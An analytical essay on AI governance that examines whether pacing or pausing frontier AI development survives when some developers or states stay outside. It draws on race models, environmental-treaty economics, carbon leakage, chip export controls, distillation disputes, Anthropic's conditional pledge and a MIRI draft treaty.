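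Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch AI's capability index by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Public releases may understate the American lead, and ChinaTalk adds two months to it because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

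If China would need a year to catch up, a lead of 4 months implies that its unaided pace is about a third of normal, and a lead of 8 months implies two-thirds. If the lead is really 4 months and China could maintain its full pace alone, it would catch up 4 months into a halt, a third of the time the AI Futures Project expects.

An outsider would catch up much sooner if it were another frontier company. Suppose one American developer refuses to join an accord, is two months behind the leader and would keep 90% of its pace without help. If the others halted, it would catch up in 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2 months. A pause that leaves out one leading American company may therefore be far less stable than one that leaves out every Chinese company, even if the first covers more of the world's compute.

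Automated research could also make the assumption of a steady pace wrong. Suppose a follower starts six months behind at half pace and, halfway through closing the gap, gets AI researchers good enough to double its pace. The first half takes six months and the second takes three, so it catches up in nine months instead of twelve. thezvi makes a related point about Kimi K3, which trailed by fewer months than earlier Chinese models, but at a time when each month brought more progress.

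Automating AI research may help the leading developers first. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that American companies' lead may be growing as they use AI to speed up their next models. If so, a rule that only cancelled this acceleration would stop the lead from growing but wouldn't shrink it. A rule that took effect after followers had automated their own research would set the leaders back much more.

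### Why a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how competition can reduce safety even when every developer wants to avoid a disaster. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

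A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If nobody knows how capable anyone is, all n teams choose the same safety level in equilibrium, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives:

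s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving enmity removes the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", a race to build AI becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if they know their capabilities, assuming that capability and skimping on safety count equally toward winning (μ = 1) and that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). A regime that publishes detailed capability scores might therefore encourage an outsider to cut safety once it learns how close it is to the leaders, although the model leaves out the benefits of publication.

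### What happens if a rule binds only the leader

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a rule that binds only some teams, but one can add it to the version of their model in which every team knows the others' capabilities. With no rule, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. If it were any safer than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake.

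Now suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and a law forces the leader to adopt a safety level of 1. The outsider can win with any safety level below 1 − Δ, so it chooses a level just under that.

| Leader's capability lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster with no rule | Risk if the rule binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | about 80% |

In every row, the outsider wins because of the rule. The rule also greatly reduces the risk of disaster when the lead is small, because an unrestrained leader would have dropped nearly all its precautions. But it increases the risk when the lead is large, because the outsider has to take far more risks to overtake the leader.

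Whether the leader welcomes the rule depends on its enmity toward rivals. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, it prefers a 10% chance of its own success to a 90% chance of a rival's, which it values at nothing. If enmity is 0.5, its expected payoff is 0.2 from racing and 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, from a careful outsider's victory, so it would be better off bound by the rule even though it would lose.

This version is too harsh in assuming that the outsider's capability doesn't depend on the leader's. With spillovers, slowing the leader would also slow the outsider, so a moderate rule might not let the outsider win. The model also allows only one winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume that the winner takes everything, and suggests that joint safety testing or profit-sharing could make AI development less like an arms race.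 If several companies can profit from similar AI models, an outsider gains less by being first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more each round. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

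Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk had a significant effect on how often they chose the unsafe option. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe more often, but this result was weaker and depended on the player's previous choice.

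Players tended to answer an opponent's caution with caution, which supports visible restraint. The result about falling behind suggests that the outsiders who are furthest behind may respond least. Both results come from exploratory analysis of volunteers in a simple game, so they only hint at how companies would behave.

### Free riders and leakage

Environmental treaties raise a similar problem, because every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it helps pay for it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that no outside authority can enforce. Such an agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

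The UN's food and agriculture agency, the FAO, gives a worked version with ten identical countries. Each country's net benefit is:

benefit = w × Q − c × q² / 2

Q is the total reduction in pollution and q is the country's own reduction. A country acting alone cuts 40 units when w is 10 and c is 0.25. Members choose their cuts to maximise their combined benefit, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members.

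| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A third country is willing to join, since it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would drop from 6,200 to 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three members and achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation, even though all ten countries would do best if everyone joined.

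The result depends heavily on the form of the costs and benefits, and with other forms a stable agreement can have anywhere from no members to full membership. In this model, members also have to do everything that serves their joint interest. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate only partially and find that a coalition can be large and grow over time. Weaker terms in an AI agreement might also attract more members.

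Some of Barrett's assumptions fit AI well. No court can force the United States or China to keep to an agreement, and a country outside would benefit from the safety that others provided. But a national government can compel its own companies, so voluntary membership is mostly a problem between states. AI also has few frontier powers, and in the FAO's version, all countries join if there are only two or three.

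Barrett's model fits AI least well in what outsiders gain. In his setting, they enjoy cleaner air, but the members' restraint doesn't help them overtake anyone. An AI developer outside a regime might gain the lead as well as the safety, so the temptation to stay out is stronger. In the FAO's version, outsiders also keep cutting 40 units however many countries join, whereas an AI developer outside a regime could speed up or slow down as others join.

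Climate economists call an increase in emissions elsewhere *carbon leakage* if a climate policy causes it. They usually express it as a share of the cut:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside ÷ reduction inside

If a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%. Leakage can happen when factories move abroad, or when lower demand for fuel makes fuel cheaper for everyone else.

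Chips could leak in a similar way. If a rule led American companies to buy fewer chips, outsiders might get them sooner or at a lower price. A rule that moved chips from research to serving customers should cause less of this leakage, because it would leave the companies' demand for hardware mostly unchanged.

Spillovers have the opposite effect. In the catch-up model, when the leaders cut their pace from 1 to 0.5, the follower's pace falls from 1 to 0.75. The leakage rate is −50%, because the follower outside the rule slows by half as much as the leaders inside it. An outsider speeds up overall only if new chips, staff and customers add more to its pace than the lost spillovers take away. For Chinese developers, the lost spillovers probably matter more, at least for the first year. An American company outside a voluntary accord already has frontier methods and can hire easily, so its leakage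 rate could well be positive.

### The case that restraint hands over the lead

An unsafe developer that wins the race could do harm that later rules cannot undo. The developers willing to accept restraint are probably the more careful ones, so a rule that covers only some developers slows those it would be best to have in the lead. For this reason, Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious labs and countries.

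The lead is also small. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". A government that pauses has to notice when the follower is close, persuade its companies to restart and wait for new training runs to finish. If that took four months, and the follower gained half a month each month, the government would have to decide to restart while it still led by at least two months, without seeing the models that Chinese companies keep internal. If automated research speeds up sharply near the frontier, a country that fell behind even briefly might never catch up.

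### The case that restraint buys time

A leader that develops AI at full speed also speeds up its followers. Amodei admits that being ahead lets Anthropic draw rivals towards better practices but "also accelerates the field". The AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. Slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

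Qian thinks China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data wouldn't change the outcome during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace advanced chips. The leaders would also keep their chips during a pause and could speed up again if a rival came too close. A follower that caught up would then have to advance without the help that got it there.

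Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time well. He still rejects a full pause, because he thinks that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### The quantities in dispute

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the question of how much American progress boosts Chinese progress. In the catch-up model, this boost is the value of *a*, and it matters as much as the length of the lead. Most of the disagreement is about six quantities.

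| Quantity | Restraint looks dangerous if | Restraint looks worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest capable outsider | It is a few weeks | It is half a year or more |
| Outsider's pace without help | It is close to normal | It is half of normal or less |
| Theft of unreleased models | Companies can already prevent it | It is easy, and improves with time spent on security |
| Speed-up from automated research | It is sudden and favours whoever gets there first | It is gradual enough for leaders to respond |
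| Safety gained from each month of delay | It is small | It is large |
| Harm if a careful outsider wins | It is nearly as bad as a disaster | It is much less bad than a disaster |

The AI Futures Project uses illustrative numbers to show how delay could improve safety. In its example, a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to around 40% as long as the United States stays ahead. These numbers can be used to calculate an acceptable risk of losing the lead. If losing it is as bad as a takeover, the chance of a good outcome is 25% without regulation and 60% × (1 − p) with it, where p is the chance that regulation causes the United States to lose its lead. Regulation is better as long as p is below about 58%.

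If extra time is less valuable, and restraint would reduce the takeover risk from 20% to just 15%, restraint is better only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 6%. Someone who accepts these numbers should want nearly every serious rival inside the regime before slowing down at all, whereas the first pair of numbers can justify a fairly risky slowdown.

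## What uncovered developers have done so far

No government or agreement has yet limited the pace of frontier AI development, so nobody has observed how outsiders respond when the leaders have to slow down. The nearest evidence comes from developers that rejected voluntary rules, Chinese companies that lost access to American chips, and companies that say they want a slowdown but are not required to slow down.

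### Meta, xAI and the EU's Code of Practice

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Rejecting all or part of the code gave neither company a head start, because the code doesn't limit how fast anyone trains models and the Act applies to them anyway. Meta was already expanding when it refused, having set up its Superintelligence Labs a few weeks earlier.

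Refusing to sign the code has had few consequences so far. The European Commission warned that companies outside the code should expect more requests for information, but its AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the office's powers from that date, which include demanding documents, running evaluations and issuing fines. Neither Meta nor xAI is publicly known to have been fined under these rules.

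It is too early to rule out a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the office five years to act. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies that sign the code can still face scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

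Meta signed the White House accord, and Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that it also joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, days after Google did. But Mark Zuckerberg resisted Amodei's call for pacing, as did Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Meta's general dislike of rules on models explains its record at least as well as its place in the race does. Being behind gives Meta an obvious reason to oppose a freeze, but Elon Musk endorsed the call even though his company xAI is also behind.

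In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU. These models handle images as well as text. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and the dispute was mainly about privacy law. It gave up some European users but trained the models anyway. A rule that depends on access to a market can change where a company releases a model without changing what it trains.

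### Training runs and legal thresholds

There is no documented case of a developer moving, splitting or shrinking a training run to stay below a legal compute threshold. The strongest hint of avoidance is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. More efficient training is a better explanation, because many of those models were far below the threshold and a company trying to avoid the law would have no reason to stop so far short. Developers also have little reason to avoid the threshold at present, since crossing it mostly means publishing documents that the leading companies largely publish already. They would have much more reason if crossing it meant a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

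If developers started avoiding a threshold, their training runs would probably cluster just below it. Regulators could look for this, but only if developers also reported the size of runs below the threshold.

Nvidia's response to American export controls is strong evidence that a company will design around a threshold when a large market depends on it. The controls of October 2022 applied to chips that combined high computing power with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second but kept their full speed for AI arithmetic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. In October 2023, the US government switched to a test based mainly on computing performance, which restricted both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's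 16-bit speed but more memory.

Developers have also moved training abroad to get around the same controls. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. The company was avoiding a limit on chips, but a limit on training runs in one country could prompt the same response.

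### The complaint that rules protect large companies

Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights complain that governments write the rules with a few large companies, which entrenches those companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the White House testing framework in August.

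The newsletter AI Central makes a similar charge against the White House accord, arguing that the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so signing required almost nothing new of them. It says a law based on the accord would force smaller rivals to build all of this from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also described the labs' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors.

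The usual reply to AI Central's argument is that thresholds exempt small firms. This is mostly true of the existing state laws, because few small firms train models large enough to be covered, and those that do have lighter duties. The argument works only if a future law leaves out such exemptions. One line in the accord suggests that its measures might later become law, but the accord doesn't specify which companies that law would cover.

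An exemption doesn't address another part of the complaint, which is that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. An exempt developer avoids a review but may also miss out on the approval, and Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. But Nolan also notes that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. The government can hold a leading developer's model for up to 30 days before release.

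Nobody has measured either effect. The available market data don't suggest that the large American companies are entrenched, at least by volume. According to The Brussels Times, American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from around 70% to around 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's price advantage because V4 Flash is a budget model, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

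This shift happened while no rule was slowing American developers. If Chinese companies keep gaining customers after a future slowdown, part of the gain will come from this existing trend rather than from the slowdown.

### Chip export controls

The export controls are the largest real case of a policy that shuts developers out. They are an imperfect test of partial coverage because they take chips away from outsiders and don't slow the leaders, whereas pacing would slow the leaders and leave outsiders their chips. The controls are still evidence of how hard outsiders work when a policy puts them at a disadvantage.

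The controls have clearly reduced China's compute, though it is hard to tell by how much. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China. The controls may therefore have cut China's share by half or more, but it would probably have fallen anyway because American cloud companies have increased their spending so much. DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company could get no more than 16,000 of the 200,000 Huawei chips it wanted. This is more direct evidence of a shortage, although he had a reason to blame his suppliers.

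The Chinese government responded by pushing AI development harder. According to *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, many Chinese companies were relying on Meta's free Llama models in the spring of 2024. Ten government agencies called one leading AI company in one month, urging it to do something about Chinese models. Beijing also loosened regulations, provided funding and rushed to install computing power. It now plans to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool by 2028.

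This fits the prediction that outsiders try harder when they have more to lose. But Chinese leaders were already alarmed by the success of OpenAI and Google, and might have done much the same without the controls.

Chinese developers have turned to Huawei partly because of Beijing's own choices. In 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Huawei's output also does not come entirely from Chinese manufacturing. US officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B processor dies, which reached Huawei despite the controls. The newer 910C uses two dies, so this supply would be enough for about a million 910Cs, more than all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

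The controls' effect on capability is much less clear than their effect on chips. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the estimates for 2026 show no obvious trend. In September, President Trump claimed the lead was larger, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A lag that stays constant in months can still mean a growing gap in capability if progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. A seven-month lag equals about eight points at the recent rate of 14 points a year, compared with about four at the earlier rate.

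The steady lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for most of the first year, and they have since used stockpiles, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. They have also learned from American models. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up by now, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

### Distillation of American models

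Anthropic published the most detailed public account of distillation in February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000 (roughly 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Developers do routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is about whether these companies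 distilled someone else's models without permission.

The evidence that distillation took place is fairly strong, even though outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs and both the company and the US government stand to gain from the accusation. There is only weak evidence of how much distillation helped. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, and DeepSeek has said that ordinary web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models, which could have the same effect without deliberate extraction.

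When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. At least one follower was therefore watching for new American models and started learning from them almost at once. MiniMax would have had less to learn from if Anthropic had released the model later, which supports the argument that slowing the leading developers would also slow their followers.

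### Beijing's response to the calls for pacing

The Chinese government rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook". In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

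Beijing was rejecting a package, so its answer doesn't show how it would respond to an offer of equal limits. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by KPBS, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (War on the Rocks) that China suspects American talk of safety is a way to "lock it in second place".

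China has not been offered equal limits. Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", and later that month, after meeting President Xi in Washington, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American side expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that the US will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

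China is evidently willing to discuss accidents and testing, which require it to give up little. The Brussels Times argues that it has good reasons to refuse a slowdown. It is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity supply faster than the United States, so a freeze would come just as those advantages were starting to matter. This motive is plausible, though the measured lag between Chinese and American models gives little support to the claim that the gap is narrowing.

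Chinese developers have released strong open-weight models throughout this period. By August, Nolan was describing releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. There has been no binding American restraint, so these releases should not be read as an attempt to exploit one. The strategy also predates the calls for pacing. In October 2025, Di argued in *China's AI Strategy* that China should use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. Open models and low prices are central to that plan.

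### Companies that want pacing and keep accelerating

Anthropic has argued for pacing more prominently than any other developer, and it has allowed the closest outside study of the speed of its research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff had access to scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of efficiency gains and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to thezvi.

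METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is consistent with several kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in quality:

| Evidence | Estimated speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Much of the evidence is secret |
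| Scores on Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The index favours tasks that are easy to check |
| Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | It leaves out newer unreleased models |
| Informal staff polls | About 12 times, for individuals' own work | Quick guesses that don't measure the company's progress |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

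The true figure could be lower if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, because later progress would then look fast by comparison. It could be higher if the scores do not yet reflect the most recent gains from automation. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat.

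The study doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, a month after METR started work, and most of the acceleration came before the essay. He later told the United Nations that Anthropic would slow its development, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, but it would have planned at least the first of them before the essay. An evaluator would need several more months of data to tell whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

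METR's finding confirms that wanting a slowdown is not enough to produce one. Anthropic's explanation is that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Some critics suspect that Anthropic's calls for pacing are marketing ahead of its stock-market listing. Anthropic would keep accelerating without a common limit under either explanation, so METR's evidence can't show which is right. Anthropic's response to a binding limit that also applied to its competitors could show this, because a sincere company would accept one.

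The estimate also matters for anyone designing such a limit. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its earlier pace, a rule that halved its speed would only return it to its 2024 and 2025 pace. If the true speed-up is 3 times, the same rule would leave the company moving 50% faster than it did then. If it is 1.3 times, the rule would slow the company to about two-thirds of its earlier pace.

### What carbon leakage suggests

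Climate policy has a much longer record of partial coverage. Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 economic studies of carbon leakage. Without a tax on carbon-intensive imports, the estimated leakage rates averaged 14% and mostly ranged from 5% to 25%. Nearly all the estimates came from simulations of future policies.

Studies of real climate policies have had mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from countries without commitments by about 8%. The EU result may be partly due to low carbon prices and the free permits given to exposed industries. Today's AI rules are also undemanding, so the absence of visible leakage under them is poor evidence of what a strict limit would do.

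A leakage rate that is tolerable for the climate could still matter a great deal in AI. Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute and a rule cuts its capabilities research by 46 units, from 66 to 20. At a leakage rate of 14%, outsiders would add about 6.4 units of research, and the world total would still fall by nearly 40. But if all 6.4 went to one outsider with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, its research would grow from about 4.1 units to 10.5, or from 6% of the leader's research compute to more than half.

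## Terms that draw outsiders in or hold them back

Even modest leakage could bring one rival close to the leader, so a regime with incomplete coverage needs terms for the developers outside it. Some encourage outsiders to join or put those that stay out at a disadvantage. Others protect members while coverage is still low.

### Waiting until enough others join

A participation trigger delays a treaty's duties until a minimum group of states has ratified it, so a state can ratify early without being bound while its rivals remain free.

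| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | 11 ratifications, from parties with two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | February 2005 |
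| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 55 ratifications, from parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | Not in force |

In the FAO's example of ten identical countries, voluntary membership stopped at three. A trigger, under which the treaty binds nobody until all ten ratify, would change that result. Each country would get 20,000 if all ten ratified, but only 3,800, the payoff with no agreement, if any refused, so all ten should ratify. This works only if the others would abandon the treaty over one refusal. If the other nine went ahead anyway, the country that refused would get 32,600.

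A high trigger also gives some countries a veto. The United States and Australia, with about 38% of the industrialised countries' emissions between them, declined to ratify Kyoto. The treaty then couldn't reach its 55% trigger without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, several months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The test-ban treaty gives each of the 44 states on its list a veto, and the holdouts include the United States, China and Russia.

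A Montreal-style trigger would work badly for AI compute. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China has about 10%. If the treaty took effect once countries with two-thirds of world compute had ratified it, the United States alone could bring it into force. To make China's ratification necessary, negotiators would have to set the trigger above 90%. At that level, the United States and China, with about 82% between them, couldn't bring the treaty into force without many smaller states.

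A treaty to limit frontier AI would be better if it named the United States and China as required members and added a test for everyone else. The test could be that no developer outside the treaty is within, say, ten points of the leader on a capability index. Two required states are far fewer than 44, although either could still block the treaty.

Compute shares work better as a trigger for an accord among companies. Of the compute used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. If the accord took effect once companies with two-thirds of this compute had joined, no company could block it alone, but it could start with one of them still racing. If the threshold were 85%, any company except SpaceXAI could block it alone.

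Montreal's negotiators could use figures from the previous year, but a compute agreement would need a more recent count because the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Its negotiators would also have to decide whether to count all the compute members hold or only what can be verified. In the middle case calculated earlier for a US–China agreement, members hold 82% of world compute, but Washington could verify only 43% and Beijing 23%. A 50% trigger would therefore be met only if unverified compute counted.

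### Anthropic's conditional pledge

A company can also make its own promise conditional. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. If systems for verifying a slowdown existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too.

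This wording leaves a lot open:

- **Who is near the frontier?** Chinese developers trail by about eight points on Epoch AI's capability index. With a five-point margin, Anthropic might have to pause once a few American companies had. With a ten-point margin, it could wait for Chinese developers too.
- **How many of them have to act?** If the pledge requires all of them, one refusal releases Anthropic.
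- **What counts as slowing down?** A rival might delay one model by a month or cut its research compute by two-thirds.
- **Who has to be convinced?** Anthropic might accept an auditor's finding that a Chinese company would reject, or the reverse.
- **Who moves first?** If every developer promises to slow down only after the others have, nobody starts.

"Expect" is also weaker than "will". Anthropic acknowledged some of these gaps when it wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Goldstein calls this an extremely complex process of arms control.

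The pledge required no sacrifice from Anthropic at the time because its conditions were far from being met. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that same week. A conditional pledge can still be useful because it gives rivals some reason to think Anthropic would match their restraint.

Anthropic's offer became harder to interpret in November, when Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He may have meant under present conditions, in which case the June pledge still stands. If he meant under any conditions, Anthropic is offering only to slow down.

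A more useful pledge would include numbers and a date. For example, a company could promise to limit capabilities research to 20% of its compute, starting 30 days after every developer within ten points of the leader had signed the same promise and admitted a named auditor. With a common starting date, no developer would have to move first, and rivals would know exactly what they had to do.

### Rewards and penalties in the MIRI draft

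A trigger gives outsiders no reason to join once a treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore included rewards for members and penalties for non-members in their draft treaty, which would ban large training runs. MIRI explains these provisions in a post about countries that refuse to join.

| What a country outside might do | How members would respond |
|---|---|
| Train dangerous models | Deny it AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and check that it isn't using members' chips remotely |
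| Sell cheaper AI services by neglecting safety | Ban imports of those services |
| Recruit members' researchers or host banned research | Forbid their own people and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist such research anywhere, and pay for former AI developers to move into safer research |
| Stay out because monitoring is expensive | Have the founding members do most of the early monitoring, and help poorer states with costs and technology |
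| Move towards superintelligence anyway | Escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, then to seizing or disabling hardware |

Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. This reward would be worth most to countries that can't afford large clusters of their own.

The first article in the draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose nuclear-armed members promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. It would also require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent non-members from developing superintelligence. A member that only wanted to regulate its own companies could therefore be drawn into a dispute with a country that had never signed.

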